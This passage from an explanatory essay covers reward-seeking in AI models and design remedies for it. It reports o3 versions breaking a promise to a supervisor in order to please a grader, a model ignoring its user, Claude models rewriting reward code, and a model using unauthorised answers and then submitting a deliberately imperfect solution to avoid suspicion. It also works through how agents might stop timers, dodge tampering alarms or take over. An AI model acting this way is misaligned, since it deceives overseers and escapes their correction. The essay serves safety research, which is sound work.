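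The experiment shows that training can lead models to use an open reward channel, but not that the models wanted reward. Giving high grades led to high reward, so training strengthened that habit, as Turner would predict. A model could pick up this habit without knowing that it was being trained.

### Siding with the grader

It is hard to tell whether a larger model wants reward, because a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model behave the same way when the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, addressed this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of the same model on invented news articles, papers and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task at any cost, while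 OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. The researchers used training rather than instructions because a capable model might have disbelieved instructions or realised that it was being tested.

One test used early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during training. None had received safety training, so they weren't the model that OpenAI released. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and then found that it couldn't complete its task without that tool. The table shows how often these versions broke the promise, based on about 300 runs for each figure.

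| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader would reward. It was already inclined to break the promise, since its 87% was close to its usual rate, but it mostly stopped when it came to believe the grader valued honesty. Both figures for the early version were well below its usual rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so many documents about honesty made both versions somewhat more honest.

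They found a similar trend in coding style, where little was at stake. In some documents, for instance, the grader preferred one way of writing a loop and users preferred another. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 followed the grader's preference more often. The models' choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European regulation changed much less, so the models weren't simply becoming more obedient to everyone.

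Training a model to cheat had an even larger effect in one case. The researchers compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the version trained to cheat. A second model trained to cheat, based on Kimi K2.5, changed much less.

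*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the research, describes a case in which a user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of text suggested that a grader was rewarding even numbers. The model decided to ignore the user and answered 4. This comes close to meeting Turner's test for a reward-seeker, although it is a single example that the researchers picked out.

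A model's written reasoning doesn't always show when it is thinking about graders. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned graders in 30–32% of their written reasoning, but acted to please a grader in 39–42% of cases. The AI company Anthropic looked inside a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.8, and detected signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of a sample of training episodes. A model must be aware of a grader to aim for its approval, but awareness alone doesn't show that it has that aim.

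These results make it harder to dismiss reward-seeking as a confusion about how training works, but they don't show why the models care about the grader's verdict. A model might value a high score for its own sake, or seek one to avoid being retrained and so protect some other goal. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up from the same research team, says the findings fit both explanations, but considers it more likely that current models simply want to please the grader. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* is more cautious. When asked whether o3 cared only about reward in its current episode, the author replied that "we can't tell what it is".

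The invented documents may also have changed the models in unexpected ways. The researchers say in the follow-up that they didn't broadly compare the models' behaviour on unrelated tasks before and after this training. In another experiment, they tried to teach Kimi K2.5 that its developers would make it forget things if it scored too well on a test. The model sometimes concluded that this had already happened, and did badly because it thought it was no longer clever enough.

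### From gaming a score to worrying about asteroids

A model that gets high scores from its grader is very different from an agent that builds a comet shield to protect its reward. The table lists four levels of behaviour to look for, and there is much less evidence for the levels near the bottom.

| Behaviour | Example | Have researchers observed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a score | Passing a program's tests without making the program work | Yes |
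| Altering the scoring | Awarding itself top marks, or rewriting the code that calculates reward | Yes, in experiments that made it easy |
| Defending the alteration | Stopping people from restoring the original scoring | No clear case |
| Spending on remote threats | Giving up reward to remove a one-in-a-billion risk to the channel | No known case |

A model can exploit a score without any interest in reward. For example, it could learn to skip every difficult test in a programming task without considering why this works. But some systems do seem to take an interest in the scoring itself. Højmark and colleagues describe a run in which a version of o3 added irrelevant code to its program because a hidden grading file checked for it.

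The self-grading models altered their own scores, but the researchers had given them the means to do so. An earlier experiment, at Anthropic in 2024, came closer to tampering in the ordinary sense. The researchers trained a Claude model on a series of tasks it could cheat at, then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model rewrote the code without being told to, but in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials.

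The nearest thing to defence is an incident Anthropic reported with Claude Mythos. According to Højmark and colleagues, the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately imperfect solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. It was trying to avoid being caught, which is one way to protect an unfair advantage. But it hadn't altered the scoring, and nobody was trying to take its access away.

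A model that resists being shut down might only be trying to finish its task, as Omohundro's chess robot would, rather than defending its reward. To test this, researchers could vary what the model believes about its reward. A reward-seeker should resist if it expects a shutdown to lower its score, and stop resisting if it expects the full score whether or not it is shut down. A model trying to finish the task should resist in both cases, as long as the work is unfinished.

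No published experiments appear to test whether trained models would give up reward to guard against remote threats. The kind of reward-seeking that researchers find most plausible in current models gives little reason to think they would. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes the standard reward-seeker as a model that cares only about reward in its current episode, where an episode is a set of actions that share the same reward. For a language model, that reward is often a single score at the end of a task.

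Suppose that a task takes an hour and ends with a reward of 1, and that an asteroid has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the computer each year. The chance of a strike during that hour is about one in 9 billion, so preventing it would be worth at most a 9-billionth of the model's reward. Even if the model treated a whole year's work as one episode with a single reward at the end, preventing a strike would be worth no more than a millionth of that reward. A grader noticing that the model had cheated would be a much bigger threat to its reward.

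Nobody knows exactly how long an episode seems to the model. Redwood Research thinks this is crucial to whether a reward-seeker would try to take over, since a model that expects its reward within minutes has very little time to attempt a takeover. It is also unclear what a reward-seeker would do after training, when nobody is giving it reward. It might behave as if it were still in training, in case it is.

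Training could also produce longer-term goals. Redwood Research describes "influence-seekers", which want to go on shaping how the AI behaves and would give up reward now to do so. If developers trained a model against visible reward-seeking, they might get an influence-seeker instead. An influence-seeker could care about dangers far beyond the current episode, but it would protect its own place in future systems and would have no reason to protect a reward channel that didn't help it stay there.

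A reward-seeker might also respond to a distant incentive, such as a reward given years later for what it does now. Redwood Research speculates that a model could help future AI systems take power because it expects them to reward it afterwards. Redwood Research also speculates that even a model that cares only about its current episode might help if it suspected that it was already in a simulation run by such a system. No experiment seems to have measured whether trained models respond to such incentives.

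Researchers could adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues to test whether a model responds to distant rewards. They could train one copy of the model on documents saying that graders will review today's work in ten years and reward it then, and another on documents saying that nobody will ever look at today's work again. If the two copies behaved differently, that would show that the model does respond to a distant reward.

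A test of precautions would have to give the model a reward worth protecting. Redwood Research describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model full control of its own training in a sealed environment and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. The developers could then let the model give up some of that reward for a safeguard against a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing the rest, and later for a safeguard against a one-in-a-billion chance. A model with a short episode should give up almost nothing for the second safeguard. If it gave up a lot, that would suggest the extreme caution that Cohen and Hutter predict, unless the model didn't believe the odds the developers gave it.

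## Which design choices would limit the precautions?

If a model would give up a lot of reward to remove a one-in-a-billion risk, engineers could shorten the time over which it values reward, change how it weighs small risks, or give it a goal other than maximising a reward number. In their 2022 paper, Cohen and colleagues discuss five kinds of remedy: short-sightedness (or "myopia"), imitation learning, quantilisation, risk aversion and inverse reinforcement learning. They raise concerns about these approaches, and Cohen discussed several approaches of his own on the podcast Hear This Idea.

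### A short horizon

An agent that values only the reward in its current episode ignores any threat that comes later. If the episode lasts an hour, the agent gains nothing from a shield that takes two hours to build, even if it can build the shield with spare energy. Heavily discounting future reward wouldn't by itself rule out a shield built that way.

Cohen found it hard to imagine an agent taking over the world for the next hour's reward, though he was nervous about testing how far developers could safely extend that time limit. He pointed out that if a timer ends the episode, the agent might stop the timer to collect more reward. Designers therefore need to ask how long stopping the timer would take, which may be much less time than taking over the world.

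For example, an agent that receives a reward of 1 per minute for an hour gets 60 in total. It could spend half the hour attacking the timer, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of extending its episode to a million minutes. It would give up 30 but gain about 1,000 on average. If the attack succeeded, the agent would have a long future to protect, and so a strong reason to guard the broken timer.

Designers could avoid this by writing the limit into the agent's calculation, so that it adds up only the next 60 rewards, whatever any clock shows. The agent would always have another 60 steps ahead of it, so it would keep guarding against threats in the next hour. But it would never begin a precaution that would take more than an hour to help.

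*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", for agents whose plans may be too sophisticated for people to evaluate. Training teaches the agent to pursue only short-term reward, but the people or systems that approve its actions can consider long-term effects. An agent that learned this properly would start building a comet shield only if its overseer approved, so its caution would depend on the overseer's judgement rather than on a wish for later reward.

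Training may not produce an agent with a short horizon, even if developers score it one episode at a time. A short-sighted agent should have no reason to deceive the developers, because deception usually means giving up reward now for more reward later. But *Open Problems with Myopia* warns that ordinary training might produce a deceptive agent anyway. A model that wanted to survive until its release would have a good reason to score well in every short episode before then.

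### A sealed room

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) combines a short horizon with physical isolation. Its agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and the agent receives a reward of 0 for each remaining step.

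By the time BoMAI's words can affect anything outside the room, it has received every reward it is designed to maximise. Taking over a power station or deflecting a comet therefore can't increase those rewards. The agent can still learn from all its earlier episodes, because learning from the past doesn't require it to maximise reward in future episodes.

The agent would still have a reason to keep the operator in the room. With 100 steps left and a reward of 0.6 at each, it would lose 60 units of reward if the door opened, so it might flatter the operator or make the conversation hard to leave. Cohen accepted on the podcast that an agent like this might trick its operator into rewarding false answers. He thought that would be bad but not a disaster, because the damage would be limited to the operator's brain.

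Cohen and colleagues found a more serious gap in their own argument. They first describe the rewards as set in stone by the time the door opens, then correct this to "set in silicon, a famously mutable substrate". An advanced agent might wonder whether it could get the operator, after leaving, to start something that would alter the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, nothing in the agent's experience rules this out, which is the same problem as with the box and the camera.

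One design makes the agent favour models in which the outside world stands still during an episode. It limits the memory a model can use to work out what happens during an episode, but not between episodes. Simulating the whole outside world during an episode takes a lot of memory, so models that treat it as frozen have an advantage. An agent that believes the outside world is frozen has no reason to try to influence it.

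The resulting guarantee applies only in the long run, because BoMAI first has to learn that influencing the outside world won't increase its reward. The proof also relies on an assumption that the researchers tested but didn't prove, and the algorithm needs far more computing power than any real machine has. Because the agent can be useful only through what its operator understands, the safest version can't run a factory or manage a long project.

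### Only two rewards that count

Threatening a reward maximiser with a huge penalty may not stop it from seizing its reward channel, because it can then give itself a reward larger than the penalty. One suggested remedy is an agent that cares only about whether its reward is exactly 1. It treats every other number, including a billion, as 0. Limiting the signal wouldn't be enough, since the agent could remove the limit, so designers would have to build the rule into how the agent makes decisions:

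R′ = R if R is 0 or 1; otherwise R′ = 0

An agent whose reward is capped at 1 gains nothing by writing in a larger number. It seizes its reward channel only if that raises its chance of receiving a 1. If its owners reward honest work 98% of the time, it leaves the channel alone when a takeover has a 90% chance of working, but seizes it when the chance is 99%.

The owners' mistakes can therefore lead the agent to attempt a takeover. Suppose they withhold the reward whenever a tampering alarm sounds, and the alarm sounds by mistake in 6% of honest episodes. A clever agent might set it off in only 1% of takeover attempts, and have a 2% chance of failing for other reasons. Honest work then gives the agent a 94% chance of a reward of 1, while attempting a takeover gives it a chance of about 97%.

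The owners could do better by rolling a die each time the alarm sounds and withholding the reward only on a six. Honest work would then give the agent a 99% chance of a reward of 1, and a takeover about a 98% chance, so the agent would stay honest. Withholding the reward less often helps here because honest work sets off the alarm more often than the clever agent's takeover does. With a clumsy agent that set off the alarm nine times out of ten, rolling the die would only weaken a deterrent that already worked.

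None of this limits the precautions of an agent that has already taken control of its reward channel. Like any agent with a capped reward, it still has a reason to raise its chance of getting a reward of 1 from 99.9% to 99.99%. A very fast agent might also complete its takeover before its owners noticed the alarm.

### Choosing from ordinary behaviour

The agents discussed so far look for the action with the highest expected reward, however strange it is. A quantiliser, a design by the researcher Jessica Taylor, instead starts with a model of ordinary behaviour, such as what a person would do in its place. It ranks the possible actions by expected reward, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random, with the same relative probabilities as in that model.

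This sets a ceiling on how often it does anything extreme. If a person would start building a fortress around the camera with probability one in a billion, and q is 1%, the quantiliser does so with a probability of at most

0.000000001 / 0.01 = 0.0000001, or one in 10 million.

That holds even if the fortress has a higher expected reward than everything else. A maximiser would choose the fortress every time.

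The ceiling applies to each choice, so the risk grows with the number of choices. If each choice has a one in 10 million chance of producing a fortress, the chance of at least one fortress after a million choices is almost 10%. The risk also depends on whether the agent chooses a whole plan or one step at a time. If building the fortress takes ten unusual decisions, each of which a person would make one time in a thousand, a person would carry out the whole plan with probability 10⁻³⁰. With q at 1%, an agent that ranks whole plans would carry it out with probability at most 10⁻²⁸. If the agent ranks each decision separately, the probability of each can rise to one in ten, and the probability of the whole plan to 10⁻¹⁰.

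On Hear This Idea, Cohen said that if the agent had an exact model of human behaviour, q could be as small as one in a trillion and the agent would be very useful yet still unlikely to take over the world. But no real model is exact. In an unfamiliar situation, a good model might assign nearly all the probability to one human action, but one in a million to each of many others that the evidence doesn't rule out, and one of those might be building the fortress.

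With q at 1%, the fortress would then have at most a one-in-10,000 chance. With q at one in a trillion, an action with a one-in-a-million probability would more than fill the best fraction, so the agent would be certain to choose the fortress if it had the highest expected reward, just as a maximiser would. To fix this, Cohen suggests an imitator that gives probability only to actions it is confident a person would take, and uses the leftover probability to ask for another demonstration. He has worked on such an imitator, but said only that using it in a quantiliser might work.

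Setting q to 100% gives pure imitation, and Cohen would prefer developers to stop there. No human has taken over the world, he said, so an imitator that did so would be making an obvious mistake. An imitator would presumably take about as many precautions as the people it copied. Other safety researchers disagree that imitation is safe, and a poor imitator could go wrong. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a poor imitator that sees a person buy paperclips, concludes that people like to acquire them, and turns the universe into paperclips.

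### A small wage for a cautious agent

Developers could also make an agent risk-averse, which would change how much it wants a large prize instead of restricting its options as quantilisation does. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AI systems so that each extra unit of money or computing power is worth less to them than the one before. Such a system would take a certain $40 over a 50% chance of $100. If it turned out to have goals its developers didn't intend, they could pay it to cooperate.

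The recommended utility function for an agent with wealth w is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where a larger α means more risk aversion. Wealth includes the present value of payments the agent expects in future. With this function, an agent's attitude to a particular gamble doesn't change as it gets richer.

Suppose α is 0.01 per dollar, and the agent estimates that a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it the universe and a 50% chance of leaving it with nothing. If it also estimates a 51% chance that people will pay it as promised for cooperating, an offer of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. That is roughly 10 cents a day if the payment is spread over time and the agent discounts at 10% a year. If the agent were 90% sure of being paid, about $81 would be enough. An agent that valued each extra dollar equally would demand more than half the universe.

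The deal works only if the agent considers payment more likely than a successful rebellion. Forethought acknowledges that an extremely powerful AI might not. It hopes that weaker systems will take the deal first and then help people make the powerful ones safe.

But an agent that is too risk-averse might prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of receiving $394 for cooperating. With the risk-aversion parameter α at 0.01 it cooperates, but with α at 0.1 it steals.

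Risk-averse people also buy insurance, and an agent that follows the formula would too. The next table shows how much the agent would pay to remove a one-in-a-million chance of losing all its wealth.

| Wealth | Agent that values every dollar equally | Agent with α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| $394 | $0.0004 | $0.005 |
| $1,000 | $0.001 | $2.18 |
| $39,400 | $0.04 | about $38,000 |

In the bottom row, the agent gives up 96% of its wealth to remove a risk that most people would ignore. The roughly $1,400 it keeps already gives it 99.9999% of the utility it could ever have, so the other $38,000 is nearly worthless to it. Forethought suggests paying agents tens, hundreds or even thousands of times the minimum, partly to allow for mistakes about how risk-averse they are. This agent's $39,400 is a hundred times the $394 minimum. The extra pay makes rebellion less attractive, but it also gives the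 agent much more reason to protect what it has.

Still, $38,000 is too little to pay for an extreme precaution such as a shield against comets. A risk-averse agent that relies on its wages might take many small precautions, but it would have good reason not to steal the resources for larger ones if the theft might lead to the loss of its wages.

Training an agent to be risk-averse would do little to limit its precautions once it has seized its reward channel. At that point it has roughly two possible outcomes: it keeps the channel and gets the maximum reward, or it loses the channel and gets nothing. When those are the only outcomes, the agent prefers the plan with the better chance of keeping the channel, however risk-averse it is.

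Cohen has worked on a version of risk aversion that concerns beliefs instead of money. His pessimistic agent keeps several models of the world that fit its experience reasonably well. It judges each plan by the model that predicts the least reward for it, then chooses the plan with the best worst case. If every plan looks bad, it asks a human mentor to act in its place.

The agent has never launched a rocket at a comet, so at least one of its models probably predicts that doing so would end in disaster, and the agent doesn't launch one. But the agent is equally pessimistic about doing nothing. If one of its models predicts that a comet will hit next year unless somebody acts, the agent expects inaction to go badly too, and it leaves the decision to the mentor. An agent with too few models may therefore try dangerous plans, while one with too many may need a person to do most of its work.

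### Giving the agent what it wants

Paying an agent in money works only if it wants something money can buy. A reward-seeker might want only a high score, which developers can supply almost for free. For example, they might find that a model mainly wants them to train on its work with a reward of 1, and doesn't care what they do with the updated model. After each task, they could use that reward to update a copy that they never release. They would withhold the reward if they caught the model undermining them, and might add a small bonus for good work.

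A satisfied agent may still protect its future reward, depending on how far ahead it looks. For example, an agent might see a 1% chance each year that its developers will permanently stop rewarding it. It might also think that a takeover has a 50% chance of success, and that success would cut the risk of losing its reward to one in a million per year.

- If it cares only about this year's reward, cooperation is worth 0.99 and a takeover 0.5.
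- If it adds up all future reward without discounting, cooperation is worth about 100 years of reward and a takeover about 500,000.

Satisfying an agent's preferences works best when the agent wants a separate, small thing from each task, because it has what it wants once it gets that thing. An agent that wants to keep its reward could still lose it later, and would take over to protect it.

Even then, the agent has to believe its developers. A model that knows people can feed it false information may doubt their promises. It may also overestimate its chances of taking over, or it might have other, more ambitious goals. If most of its unwanted motives are easy to satisfy but a few aren't, satisfying the easy ones leaves it free to concentrate on the rest. Some people also expect a model with a guaranteed score to put less effort into its work.

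Redwood Research's "spillway" proposal is to deliberately give a model a motive that is easy to satisfy. A spillway is a channel that carries excess water safely past a dam. In a model, the equivalent would be a desire to score well on the current task, by whatever criteria the developers describe. If a badly designed task rewarded cheating during training, the developers would hope that training strengthened this desire and not a more dangerous one. After release, they would tell the model that it will get the maximum score whatever it does, so the desire would no longer affect its choices.

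This motive is unusual because it has no obvious reward channel. Redwood Research specifies that the score shouldn't be a number stored anywhere. It compares the model to a student who takes pride in work that deserves a good grade, even if the teacher writes down the wrong one. A model like that would have no reason to protect a memory cell from cosmic rays. The design also limits the motive to the current task, so later threats wouldn't matter to the model. And it makes the model trust what developers say about scoring, so that it doesn't keep looking for more certainty.

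The proposal could fail if the model cheats out of habit. A model that has learned to end a program early whenever its tests fail may keep doing so after it hears that its score is guaranteed. The desire to score well could also displace the good motives that are supposed to take over once that desire is satisfied. The model might also be less able to use skills it learned for the sake of its score when the score no longer matters to it. Redwood Research lists these risks itself, and said its experiments were still in progress when it published the proposal.

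### Judging plans by the present reward function

Another approach is to make the agent stop caring about the number that arrives later. Everitt and colleagues use causal diagrams to work out when this removes the reason to tamper. An arrow in such a diagram means that one thing can influence another. An agent can have a reason to influence something for the sake of reward only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its actions to its reward. An ordinary reward maximiser has two such paths:

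- action → state of the world → reward
- action → reward function → reward

The first path to reward is doing the task, and the second is tampering with the program that calculates the reward. If a path is missing, the agent has no reason to seek reward that way, but if it exists, the agent only might have one.

To remove the second path, designers can make the agent score every imagined future with its current reward function. At step k, the agent adds up R(Sₜ; Θₖ) over future steps t instead of R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state of the world at step t and Θₜ stands for the reward function in use at that step. The agent then has no incentive to rewrite its reward function to give higher scores later, because those scores would not count towards the sum.

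A longer path remains, however:

action → later reward function → later action → state of the world → reward by the present function

If somebody changes an agent's reward function, the agent will act differently afterwards, and its current function may give those later actions a low score. An agent that foresees this has a reason to keep its reward function as it is. Everitt and colleagues also remove this incentive, by having the agent plan as if it will keep using its current function, whatever happens to that function later.

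They illustrate the difference with a small grid of rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function rewards rocks by mistake. Visiting the user corrects the reward function, and two tiles let the agent itself change the reward for rocks and diamonds.

| Agent | What the best version of it does |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward arrives | Makes both rocks and diamonds count as good, then collects both |
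| Uses its present function and foresees changes to it | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its present function and ignores future changes | Leaves the special tiles alone, doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds |

The second agent might protect its reward function from accidents, such as a cosmic ray, and from changes by its own developers, while the third would not protect it from either. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between them depends on whether protecting the function from accidents matters more than letting people change it.

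Under either design, the agent no longer has a special interest in the reward number, but it still has a reason to build a comet shield. Like Omohundro's chess robot, it can't finish its work if something destroys it first.

The agent could also corrupt the inputs to its reward function instead of the function itself. Its actions would affect a sensor, which would change the observation used to calculate the reward. For example, a self-driving car might find a fault in its satellite receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and then stop driving. One remedy is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. The car would then receive no reward for the false reading, because it believes that it hasn't arrived. This works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent has no reason to change how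 it forms them.

The two remedies can work together, but they rest on assumptions that may not hold. For instance, they assume that the reward function has no direct effect on the world. If other people could read it, the agent might change it to convince them that it was cooperative. Even with both remedies, the agent can still game a badly chosen reward function.

Designers could have the agent learn what people want by watching them, as in inverse reinforcement learning, instead of fixing the reward function in advance. The agent assumes that people's actions serve some goal, tries to work out what it is, and pursues it. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent of this general kind may still seek more information about its goal, and could interrogate people by force to get it. Cohen worries that, because the agent has to receive its record of people's actions through some machine, it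 might conclude that the purpose of those actions was to put human-looking data into the machine. It might then take over the machine to keep the data coming. He thinks the agent might find that idea less plausible from the start than the equivalent idea about reward.

An agent acts on its beliefs about what it can influence, and these may differ from what a causal diagram shows. Cohen and colleagues drew this lesson from BoMAI. Their diagram contained no path from the outside world to the current episode's reward, but the agent could still have believed that such a path existed.

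| Proposal | Step in the argument that it blocks | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | Later threats reduce the reward the agent values | The agent stops the clock, or training gives it longer-term goals |
| Sealed room with a short horizon | Power outside the room can raise its reward | It believes that later events could change rewards it has already received |
| Only rewards of 0 and 1 count | A larger number makes a takeover worthwhile | A takeover still gives it a better chance of a 1 |
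| Quantilisation | It picks the best action, however unusual | Its model of people gives extreme actions too much probability |
| Risk aversion about resources | A huge prize justifies a risky rebellion | It thinks rebellion is safer than relying on people, or overpays for protection |
| Pessimism about untried plans | It tries new ways to protect itself | Doing nothing looks equally dangerous |
| Satisfying its preferences | It has to take control to get what it wants | It wants the supply to last, doubts the promise or has other goals |
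| Spillway motive | It has a physical reward signal to guard | It cheats from habit, or loses its better motives |
| Present reward function | Changing the function brings more reward | It deceives the function, or protects itself to finish its work |
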